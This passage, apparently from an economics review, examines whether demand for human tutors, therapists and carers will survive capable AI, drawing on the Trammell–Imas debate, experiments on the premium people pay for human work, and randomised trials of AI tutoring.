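But there is still only one unit of human service per person, so higher spending raises its price without increasing the supply. How much each person gets depends on their share of total income. Suppose a tenth of people have budgets of 5.5 and the rest have 0.5, which keeps the average at 1.

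| Machine goods per person | Human service for each rich person | Human service for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.49 |

The rich tenth receive 55 per cent of income. With five units of machine goods per person, they get 83 per cent of the human service. With ten, they get about 55 per cent, the same as their share of income. Abundant machine goods therefore more than double what everyone else receives, because even poor people no longer need to spend much on other things. Cheaper machines do not close the remaining gap, which comes from unequal incomes.

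The model leaves out public provision and assumes that workers can't provide more service. It also assumes that machines only make more of the same things, which is the main assumption Trammell later disputes.

### Why demand for people could still shrink

Trammell thinks people will keep inventing machine-made goods that they want more than human service. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, because everyone would have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would always need a singer. Singers today still earn almost none of it, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

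He adds this to the model by letting the most enjoyment that machine goods can provide, N, rise as people invent new ones:

enjoyment = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

If N and K are both 5 and there is one unit of human service, people spend about 17 per cent of their budgets on human service. If K doubles with no new inventions, that share rises to 21 per cent. But if inventions double N as well, it falls to 9 per cent. A society with the same machines could therefore spend a larger or smaller share of its income on human service, depending on whether those machines make familiar things or new ones.

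In one version of Hubmer's model of the United States, the shift of richer households towards labour-intensive products raised workers' share of income by 4.0 percentage points between 1950 and 1982, while technology lowered it by 3.6 points. From 1982 to 2007, the shift in spending added almost as much, 3.6 points, but technology lowered the share by 8.0 points because cheaper equipment replaced workers faster than before.

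People could also spend their money on other things that remain scarce, such as natural beaches and private flight paths, or on contests in which they care about outspending a rival, such as lawsuits. Those who want to live longer or give to charity may always find more uses for machines. Trammell also doubts that the desire for status will sustain demand for human work, since the very rich already compete over who owns the most valuable companies as well as who has the most staff.

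His other main argument concerns time. A film that costs nothing still takes two hours, and most people would refuse to watch most films even for free. The same could happen to human service once machines offer something better to do. In this version of the model, L is the share of a person's time that they spend on human service, and N is the quality of machine goods:

enjoyment = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

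An hour with a person is worth 1, and an hour with machine goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). Once the machine hour is worth more than 1, people choose no human service, even if it is free. Trammell expects this to happen to taxi drivers, because many passengers already prefer driverless cars.

The argument from time is strong for concerts and weaker for care. Someone who needs help getting dressed has to spend that time whether a carer or a machine helps, and can listen to music meanwhile. A child's school day is also already set aside for learning, so human teaching would lose time to an AI tutor only if families thought an hour with the tutor was better for the child.

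Trammell names nursing and teaching among the few services in which machines have not displaced labour over the long run. He thinks this is mainly because no machine could do the work. If that is right, today's demand for nurses is a poor guide to demand once machines can nurse. He grants that people sometimes prefer a human for being human, as in chess, where they pay more to watch human players than stronger programs. But he doubts that this preference can keep a large share of spending on human services when people could instead buy everything that intelligent machines might invent.

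### What do today's rich reveal?

Imas replied that Trammell looked at too narrow a group of workers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only about 1.1 per cent of the American economy, and performers are only part of that. Imas's relational sector also includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, which he says employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects machines to take over the impersonal parts of these jobs and customers to pay mainly for the human part.

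He also pointed to billionaires, who could buy any machine-made product yet pay for handmade clothes, original art and food that other people prepare. If ordinary people become rich enough, they may do the same.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. If growing richer made everyone spend like the rich of an earlier age, performers would now receive a large share of all income, but they receive almost none. An American with $40,000 in 2026 does not spend it like someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, because different things are for sale. By the same reasoning, a middle-class family in 2060 may not want what a billionaire wants now.

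Imas said the comparison with a medieval lord was unfair because the lord had no machine-made alternative to his tailor, whereas today's rich can choose from many automated products and still want human work. Trammell thought this missed his point that machines have not yet invented whatever would draw the rich away from human work. But he accepted that if services such as medicine count as partly relational, the relational sector may have grown over the centuries and could keep growing.

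Imas's broader group is more relevant to teachers, therapists and carers, but it is weaker evidence of a preference for humans, because families who hired a nurse in the past had no machine to choose instead. Trammell's objection is hard to refute because it rests on products that nobody has invented yet. It is a reason to treat the habits of the rich as evidence more about the next few years than about the distant future.

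A suggestion by Hubmer could help explain why those habits don't last. Luxuries may contain so much labour, he suggested, because they are often new and richer households try them first. If so, later buyers would get a more automated version. Streaming is a loose parallel, since it gives all-day music to families that could never have hired a musician.

### Could the rich employ everyone else?

Even if the rich keep wanting human service, there may be too few of them to employ everyone else. Suppose each person in the richest 1 per cent had somebody looking after them for all 112 waking hours each week. If staff worked 40 hours a week, each rich person would need about three of them, and together the rich would employ about 3 per cent of the population. Employing half the population would take about 50 full-time staff for each rich person. The rich could employ more people by ordering handmade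 furniture or clothes, which take workers' time but little of the buyer's. But Imas accepts that time still limits how much human service anyone can use.

If displaced workers crowded into these jobs and pushed pay down, the rich could buy human service cheaply, while the people providing it could not afford it themselves. This would be a harsher two-tier system than the one Korchevskyi forecasts, where human teachers are scarce.

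In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) define "nostalgic jobs" as work that people want a human to do even though a machine could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs will survive only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines perform as well or better, and can afford human labor.

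They suggest that a robot priest with a deep understanding of people might pass as human, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes. This is a serious problem for therapy by text message, where the client never sees the therapist, but hardly a problem for home care. They also think people may come to see a preference for humans as wrong where machines are safer or fairer. Parents might feel this way if an AI tutor noticed a reading disorder that teachers usually miss.

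The income condition matters most for the forecast because it determines whether ordinary families can still afford human service. Korinek and Juelfs point out that the money needn't come from wages, since families could pay a tutor out of state benefits or dividends if AI's profits reached them that way. They warn that without such income, there might be too few nostalgic jobs to keep wages above the cost of survival.

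### The labour share and the price of a tutor

Much of the dispute between Imas and Trammell concerns the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. This share can fall sharply without making tutors unaffordable for workers. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of machines, land and companies receive 40. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and the labour share falls to 20 per cent. Workers now receive 200 units, so if their number hasn't changed, average pay has more than tripled. If tutors earn the average wage, a worker on average pay still works one hour to pay for an hour of tutoring.

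The owners' position has changed far more, because their income has risen from 40 to 800. It was once enough to pay two thirds of the country's workers, and now it could pay all of them four times over. The owners could use it to outbid workers for the best tutors and nurses. If they invest it in more machines instead, as Trammell expects many of the richest to do, they will leave most tutors for everyone else to hire.

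A high labour share would not guarantee access either. Trammell points out that it could stay high because a few top entertainers earn enormous sums, while typical pay falls as a share of the economy. A parent on typical pay would then find it no easier to hire a tutor, because tutors might work for the top earners instead.

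## Do people pay more for a human when a machine does as well?

Imas and Trammell disagree mainly about the distant future. Researchers can already test the narrower question of whether people will pay extra for a human when a machine available today does the job as well. In a few experiments, participants spend real money. In most, they only give a rating or make an imagined choice, and the preference for humans looks much stronger in those experiments.

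### Games, stories and prints

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for small computer games with 1,025 Americans. Human designers improved a plain starting game, such as one with falling blocks, by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the competing version, an AI model wrote a single instruction and the same agent carried it out. Consumers tried a game and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play it instead of the plain one. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had offered more paid that price out of their bonus, so people had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

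In the first study, consumers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. Games by game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals also drew lower offers than the AI's, though the gap was smaller. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more.

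The experimenters told some consumers who had designed each game. Across the studies, AI-designed games earned 6.8 cents more when consumers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference well within what chance could produce. The label gave new information, because consumers who weren't told couldn't guess the designer. They put the chance that a human had designed a game at 59.3 per cent for AI games and 58.2 per cent for human ones. Telling consumers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

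Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the prices were small and that each game took minutes to make and about a minute to play. They are less sure that the result applies to star musicians and authors, and they think buyers might favour a designer they had got to know. The human label was also weak because AI had written the code for every game. In art auctions by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas, described in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, even slight AI involvement greatly reduced what people would pay. If the same is true of games, buyers may not have seen any of them as really human-made.

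Ratings can be a misleading guide to what people will pay. In another experiment with real stakes, Abel and Johnson (*AI Bias for Creative Writing*, 2025) gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Those told it was by AI rated it lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to read the rest.

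Seeing human and AI work side by side can also affect how people value them. Columbia Business School reports that participants in one exercise valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made, but they rated the human-labelled art more highly only when they saw both kinds together. A parent choosing between human and AI tutoring makes this comparison, unlike a pupil whose school offers only an AI tutor. However, many consumers in the game market also saw both kinds and paid no extra for the human-made ones.

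### Wanting what others cannot have

Imas's theory that people want things partly because others go without them comes with experiments of its own. Imas and Madarász (2022), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, express the idea as a formula, which for two people is:

value to me = v₁ + α × (v₂ − v₁), if v₂ is larger than v₁

value to me = v₁, otherwise

Here v₁ is what the thing is worth to me for its own sake, v₂ is what it would add for someone who has to go without it, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much I enjoy having what they lack.

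In their first experiment, people bid for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some people at random from buying it, the others offered nearly 50 per cent more. In an auction for the same shirt among groups of six, bids were nearly 60 per cent higher when two people were barred than when all six could bid, even though the remaining bidders had fewer rivals. The increase disappeared when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the shirt less than they did. The effect also appeared in an anonymous online sale of an art print, so people weren't simply showing off.

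Imas and Mandel then compared human and AI art. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas thinks people assume that AI work can always be copied, whatever the seller promises. These percentages don't measure how much more people paid for human art overall.

The formula suggests how buying for status would affect the market for tutors, although nobody in these experiments was buying lessons. Suppose an hour with a human tutor is worth $30 to family A and $60 to family B, and α is 0.5.

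| Situation | Worth to A for its own sake | What B is missing | Most that A would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A can get a human tutor | $30 | $60 | $45 |
| Both can get one | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Only A can get one, but both have a good AI tutor | $10 | $20 | $15 |

The status motive adds $15 if B has no human tutor and nothing if B has one. A public guarantee of human teaching would therefore reduce what rich families pay for it. A good AI tutor would also shrink the status premium, because B would miss the human less. In this model, the wish for status can strengthen a preference for humans, but it can't sustain one once everyone has lost interest in having a human.

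Family B would pay $60 whether or not A had a tutor, since nobody wants one more than B does. Status therefore raises the bids of families who need a tutor less, and they may then outbid a poorer family that needs one more. Similarly, someone in severe distress wants a therapist for relief and gains little from knowing that others lack one.

Sellers could profit from turning some customers away. In the print experiment, barring 40 per cent of customers at random would have raised profits if each print cost at least $2 to produce. An expensive tutoring agency might likewise prefer a waiting list to hiring more tutors. McGurk and Khachaturov expect verified human work to become a status good, but they acknowledge that no one has systematically documented demand for it rising with its price.

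### When attention is part of the service

A game's designer finishes it before anyone buys it and never learns whether a particular player enjoyed it, whereas a therapist has to listen to each client, remember last week's session and respond to what the client says now. If the client later discovers that no person was listening, they may feel that they never received what they paid for, even if every reply was helpful. McGurk and Khachaturov use the term "constitutive human presence" for cases where a particular person's judgement, attention or responsibility is part of what the buyer wants.

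Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people value a human presence when the words stay the same. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI. The researchers told some of them that a human had written it, and those people found it more empathic and supportive.

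*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that the effect depended on the kind of reply. Replies that showed an understanding of the person's feelings were rated almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI. Replies that shared those feelings or expressed concern were rated higher when labelled as human. People seemed to accept that a machine could understand them but not that it could care about them.

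Many participants also chose to wait for a human rather than get an immediate AI reply. Some waited only to have a human read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. Because waiting takes time, these choices are better evidence than ratings of what people would give up for a human. They aren't a pure test of what people would give up when quality is equal, however, because many who waited expected a human to understand them better.

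If this pattern extends to teaching, families might be content to have a machine explain fractions but still pay for a person who cares whether their child learns them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 computer science students each had one text session with a tutor presented as human and one with a tutor presented as AI, but the same person answered in both. The students rated the two tutors' feedback as about equally useful. They rated their connection with the "human" tutor somewhat higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

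In interviews, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some dismissed its praise as artificial. Some worked harder when they believed a human was there, while others became afraid of making mistakes or asking too many questions. The study included too few students to show how common each reaction is. Vu and colleagues also review earlier research, which had mixed results. In one study, students trusted a grader more when they thought it was human, but in others they trusted feedback more when they thought it came from AI.

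### Choosing a therapist or a doctor

In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, summarised in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40 per cent of people signed up for a free stress diagnosis by a human, but only 26 per cent did when a computer would make it. The researchers had told both groups that the diagnosis was equally accurate. People therefore preferred a human at equal quality, but because the service was free, the experiment doesn't show what they would pay.

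To study how much people would pay, researchers mostly use choice experiments, in which people choose between imaginary services that differ in several ways at once. *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population* (Jagemann et al., 2024) asked 2,108 Germans to choose between mental health treatments that varied in who provided them, what they covered, how fast feedback came and what they cost. People preferred a psychotherapist to AI. On a scale where zero is the average for each feature, AI scored −54 among men and −61 among women. Full insurance cover scored about +100 for both, so cost also mattered a lot. A patient who prefers a human therapist might still accept AI if it were free and the therapist were not.

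*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness mattered most to people in 17 of those uses, which suggests that many patients might choose a machine if it were clearly better. But in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients preparing for surgery said they would rather get worse information from a doctor than much better information from an AI with no doctor present.

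*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the preference varies by task. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking how much of various tasks they would hand to it.

| Area | Would hand over nothing | Trust in AI (1 to 5) | Typical one-off payment for an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 2.49 | $5 |
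| Learning and skill development | 9.7% | 3.33 | $10 |
| Travel | 10.4% | 3.32 | $5 |

People least wanted automation in mental health, where 43.9 per cent of answers gave an AI service a value of zero. Answers about learning were more like those about booking a trip. This suggests that human therapists will keep a premium more easily than human tutors, although the respondents were adults thinking about their own learning and might want something different for a young child. The payments were also hypothetical, and one answer, for an unspecified task, was $200,000.

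On average across all tasks, people trusted a human-AI team about as much as a human alone, and more than an AI alone. Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, found a similar preference for combining the two among 82 Australians who had discussed their mental health with both. Participants trusted professionals more and felt better supported by them, but strongly preferred AI for cost and ease of access. In an ideal world, 52.4 per cent said they would use both, 26.8 per cent only a professional and 19.5 per cent only AI.

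Patients may nonetheless think less of a professional who uses AI. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) described doctors to 1,762 American adults. Participants most trusted doctors described as not using AI and least trusted those described as using it extensively. Yet in most of the studies reviewed in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, patients preferred a doctor who used AI to a doctor or an AI alone. The results may conflict partly because participants were asked different questions. Chen and Cui's participants each judged a single doctor, for whom using AI could look like a weakness, while the cancer patients could compare a doctor who used AI with an AI alone.

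None of these experiments tested whether people would spend their own money on a human tutor, therapist or carer when an equally good machine was available. The largest gap in the evidence is elder care, because bathing or lifting someone involves dignity and touch, which experiments with text messages can't test. A person may also want a human for company but prefer a machine's help with using the toilet.

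### Does the preference fade with use?

A preference based on unfamiliarity should weaken as people get used to AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI got better ratings than the human only from people who had asked for an AI. But talking to it made people more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had wanted a human.

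The human partners were friendly strangers who were also taking part in the study, and a trained therapist might have done better. Before the conversations, people expected a human to give advice as good as a chatbot's and more emotional support, but also to judge them more harshly. A client who is ashamed of something may prefer the machine because no person is there to judge them.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Similarly, Wheeler's survey found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it. That could be because people who like AI use it more. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the experiments by Shi and colleagues.

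There are signs that some of the preference for humans is lasting. The Australians in Franze's study had used both kinds of help and still trusted the professionals more. In the surgery study, patients' preference for a doctor did not change during the consultation, even among those using ChatGPT. But neither study followed people for years, and someone who grows up with an AI tutor may feel differently from someone who first used one at 40.

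### Does it rise with income?

There is very little evidence that richer people prefer humans more strongly. In Wheeler's survey, people with higher incomes wanted slightly more automation, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.062). The survey was small and did not ask people to pay for human service, so it can't rule out a preference that appears only when people spend money.

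Human service can become a premium good even if everyone has the same tastes, as Trammell's small model showed, but tastes could then diverge. If people on low incomes use AI because it is cheap, and using it makes them like it more, they may choose it even when they can afford a human.

### Proving that a person did the work

A premium for humans gives sellers a reason to fake human involvement. This could easily work, since people in Rubin's experiment felt more supported by AI-written messages when the researchers attributed them to a human. A text therapy company could give its chatbot a human name and photograph, or a real therapist might paste in a chatbot's replies while seeing several clients at once. A supervisor could also sign off hundreds of AI sessions without reading them, so clients could hold someone responsible even though no human had paid attention to them.

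McGurk and Khachaturov therefore propose a system for verifying human work. Existing "content credentials" can record how someone made a file, including whether they used AI, but not whether a therapist listened. Software that tries to detect AI-written text is unreliable, and even a correct result wouldn't show whether the therapist was attentive, since she might use AI to tidy her notes and still give the client her full attention. Under the proposal, a record would state what each person did, such as writing the reply, reviewing it, taking legal responsibility or talking to the client.

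To protect workers, the proposal would also confirm their role without continuous monitoring, let them move their records between platforms, and require audits of any system that scores how "human" they seem. Without such rules, a tutoring platform could keep most of the premium by controlling who gets the human label. Certification could also exclude the people who provide much of today's human care, many of them women, migrants and low-paid workers who may not be able to afford it.

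Privacy is harder to protect in therapy than in most work. The best proof that a therapist paid attention would be a recording of the session, which many clients would refuse. A professional body could instead check a therapist's identity, limit how many clients she sees and investigate complaints, but none of this would show whether she wrote a particular message herself.

If fakes became common online, buyers who wanted to be sure of a human might pay to meet one in person, which would avoid much of the problem. Meeting in person costs more because the carer has to travel and can't see clients in other cities.

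## Does AI teach as well as human teachers and tutors?

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of AI and human tutors so far. The study, conducted in the summer of 2026, included 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, who were learning to answer questions like those on the GRE, an exam that many graduate schools use for admissions.

In each session, a participant answered 27 quantitative or verbal questions and reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching videos unrelated to the exam, and took a second test of similar difficulty without help. The 13 AI tutors were general-purpose models with brief instructions, and they taught by typed chat. The human tutors taught by video call, and each had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least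 five years.

Scores rose by 6.2 percentage points more with an AI tutor than with the videos, and by 7.0 points more with a human. Either gain is a little under two extra correct answers out of 27.

### What "equivalent" means here

Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring statistically equivalent. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it only shows whether a difference is too large to be chance. A very small study will usually find no significant difference, even between a good tutor and a bad one. In an equivalence test, researchers set the largest difference they would ignore, then estimate the range in which the true difference probably lies. They claim equivalence only if that whole range falls within the limit.

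Northcutt and colleagues set the limit at a quarter of a standard deviation, which here was about 4 percentage points, or one question out of 27. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's result and the average.

| Questions | AI gain minus human gain (points) | 90% interval | Limit | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | +0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
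| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |
| Combined | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |

The interval for verbal questions extends beyond the limit. It also lies entirely below zero, so the human tutors were probably somewhat better at teaching those questions. But the researchers couldn't establish that the gap between human and AI tutors differed between the two kinds of question.

A limit of 4 points is generous when human tutoring added only 7. In a large enough study, an AI tutor that delivered half of the human benefit could pass. The combined result was better than that. Even at the bottom of its interval, the AI tutors would fall only about 30 per cent short of the human benefit.

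The comparison includes only 140 sessions with human tutors, against 2,139 with AI, and only nine human tutors for each kind of question. Leaving out any one of these tutors didn't change the combined result. The quantitative result was less robust and did not hold in a simpler analysis that ignored students' starting scores.

### The price of a percentage point

The cheapest AI tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents in computing per session, or half a cent for each percentage point that a student gained. Northcutt and colleagues priced a human tutor at $75 an hour, which comes to $4.81 per point, about 918 times as much. The gap would still be large if an app, support staff and profit made the AI session a hundred times more expensive, since it would then cost less than $7.

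Students didn't clearly learn more from more expensive AI tutors either. The most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost about $21 a session, but the researchers found no reliable differences in learning among the 12 AI tutors that taught both kinds of question.

The study had no group that practised GRE questions alone, so some of the benefit may come from practice rather than teaching. It also measured only what students could do immediately afterwards.

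Handshake AI, part of the student careers platform Handshake, ran and funded the study and has published the data. It paid participants $50 each and excluded those who made too little effort on the tests, for example by leaving half the questions blank or rushing. It also excluded the roughly 8 per cent of AI sessions in which the student sent fewer than three messages or attempted fewer than five practice answers, but didn't apply this rule to human sessions. This screening makes sense for measuring how well a model teaches someone who is trying to learn, but schools also have to teach pupils who aren't trying.

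### When pupils have to ask for help

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied an AI tutor for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The tutor, Khanmigo, is made by the online learning organisation Khan Academy and gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued as before, often with maths software that had no chatbot.

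Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. The second-year gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The average includes pupils who had left remedial maths because they improved. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part throughout the second year was 0.14 standard deviations.

AI may have contributed little even to this gain. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, which is similar to what earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor (0.005 on average and 0.009 in the most efficient classrooms).

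Pupils' messages to Khanmigo help explain why. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About 39 per cent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only one message in seven contained a question about maths or a step of reasoning.

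Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* argues that pupils can reveal confusion to a patient AI tutor that they would be embarrassed to show classmates or even a human tutor. Pupils in Tennessee had the chance to do this every day but mostly didn't. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils wrote no more often than before. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's own leaders have called Khanmigo, its AI tutor, "a non-event" for most students.

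The program was still cheap for the gains it produced. It cost about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. A human program that cost $3,000 and raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations would cost $1,000 per tenth of a standard deviation, compared with $19 to $25 for Khan Academy with Khanmigo.

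By this estimate, the software is 40 to 50 times cheaper per unit of learning, far less than 918 times. A school also can't use the savings to buy the larger gain, because four licences for the same child don't teach four times as much. The $15 also excludes the wages of the adult in the room, which the district was already paying.

### Children left alone with a reading tutor

Younger children may find it even harder to learn from an AI tutor if they have to take the initiative. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports on trials in two American school districts with 355 pupils in the first five grades. Every child had scheduled time for an AI reading program. Some worked alone, while others sat in groups of two to five with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but left the reading instruction to the program.

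Among the children working alone, 39 per cent in one district and 47 per cent in the other never used the program. Average use in the two districts was about 2 and 5 minutes a week, compared with the 30 minutes the provider recommended. Children who used it tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education, so the program mostly did not reach the children who most needed practice.

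The helpers raised use by about 1 minute a week in one district and 4 in the other, even though they spent up to half of each session talking with the children. Pupils with a helper read 71 and 80 per cent more stories in the two districts, but from a very low base. Their reading scores did not improve. That isn't surprising, because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of reading over the whole trial in one district and 98 in the other.

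These results are a weak test of what a skilled adult could achieve, because the helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and middle-school pupils in the other. How a school ran the sessions may have mattered more than the helpers did. In the second district, children working alone averaged 18 minutes a week at one school and 3 at the other, although the 18-minute average comes from only 13 children.

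A mother in SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes two ways a reading program can fail. When one of her children stumbled over "usually", the program tried to spend time defining it, though the child already knew the word. Her son looked at the screen and refused to start. A better model could fix the first problem but could do little about a child's refusal to start.

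### Better results in Sierra Leone and England

Pupils used AI much more when a teacher built the lesson around it. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial by the company and its partner Fab AI in 48 maths classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, were to use the Gemini chatbot in half their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device, led a discussion and summarised the main points. Teachers in the other classrooms received the same training but taught without Gemini.

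Google hoped each pupil would use Gemini for 12 hours, and 69 per cent reached that target. Only about 3 per cent of messages were off-topic. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classrooms than in the comparison classrooms, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled, leaving out about a fifth, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

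Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained an estimated 0.45 or so, compared with about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below it. Google suspects that weaker readers and pupils with little computer experience found the chatbot harder to use.

The trial in Sierra Leone compared teachers with Gemini to teachers without it, and Google describes the teachers' work as just as essential to the results as the software. The trial therefore did not test using AI instead of hiring teachers, which governments might be tempted to do in countries like Sierra Leone that have too few qualified ones.

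*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring with independent revision. Pupils in English secondary schools revised a science topic for the GCSE, the national exam usually taken at 16, for half an hour a week over four weeks. Some used an AI tutor called Medly, and the others revised however they liked. The Medly group then scored 14.0 out of 35 on average and the others 11.4, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Disadvantaged pupils seemed to gain about as much as the rest, but the estimate for them was imprecise.

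The researchers call this result preliminary. Nearly a third of the 929 pupils did not take the final test, and more of those pupils were in the ordinary revision group. AI marked the answers before teachers checked them. The pupils had already learned the topic from a teacher, so the trial shows that Medly can be better than revising alone, but not that it can replace the original lessons.

### When the AI does the work

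An AI tutor can also leave pupils worse off. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Teachers first reviewed a maths lesson, according to KQED, an American public broadcaster. Classes then practised with a plain version of ChatGPT, a tutoring version or no technology. The tutoring version had instructions designed to protect learning, along with the correct solutions.

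During practice, pupils with plain ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher. But on an exam without help, the plain ChatGPT group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils without AI. They had used ChatGPT as a "crutch", in the researchers' word, and learned less. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the tutoring group did about as well on the exam as the pupils without AI. The tutoring version's safeguards therefore removed the harm, but its users learned no more than pupils without AI, despite their higher practice scores.

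A school that looked only at practice scores would have misjudged both versions. This matters because schools and parents see homework marks every week but exam results perhaps once a year.

Other experiments have found no such harm, and teaching students to use AI well has had mixed effects. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes. Access to ChatGPT made no significant difference to their later scores, with or without advice on how to learn from it. In another experiment, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Those who used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only the lecture slides, while those who used AI without the prompts scored barely higher.

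Later AI tutors try to make pupils think more. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County the same maths software, with or without AI help. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they recovered better from mistakes. A week later they did slightly better on the material they had practised, but only if the software had also made them master each step before moving on, and this gain was barely distinguishable from chance.

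Two members of the Turkish team, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, later helped to build a tutor that also chooses the next problem. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had a chatbot that held back answers until the student had made a serious effort. For half of the students, the system also used their conversations and attempts at code to estimate what they knew and choose problems of suitable difficulty. The others worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard.

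Students given the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, apparently because they engaged more with the practice. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't measure how much students learned from AI overall. The students also had a strong reason to work, since the course led to a certificate they could use in college applications.

For pupils who do the practice, these designs have largely fixed the problem found in Turkey. But a tutor that makes pupils think takes more effort to use than one that gives answers, and many pupils in Tennessee responded by ignoring it.

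### What the human still supplies

AI now looks like a reasonable replacement for a human instructor for learners who will do the work anyway. The participants in StudentBench had volunteered and passed the effort screen. Oreopoulos and Low also describe an experiment in which Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a specially built AI tutor as in a well-designed class. Human tutors for exams like the GRE may therefore find it hard to charge for better results, at least in maths, but they could still charge for a weekly appointment that makes someone study.

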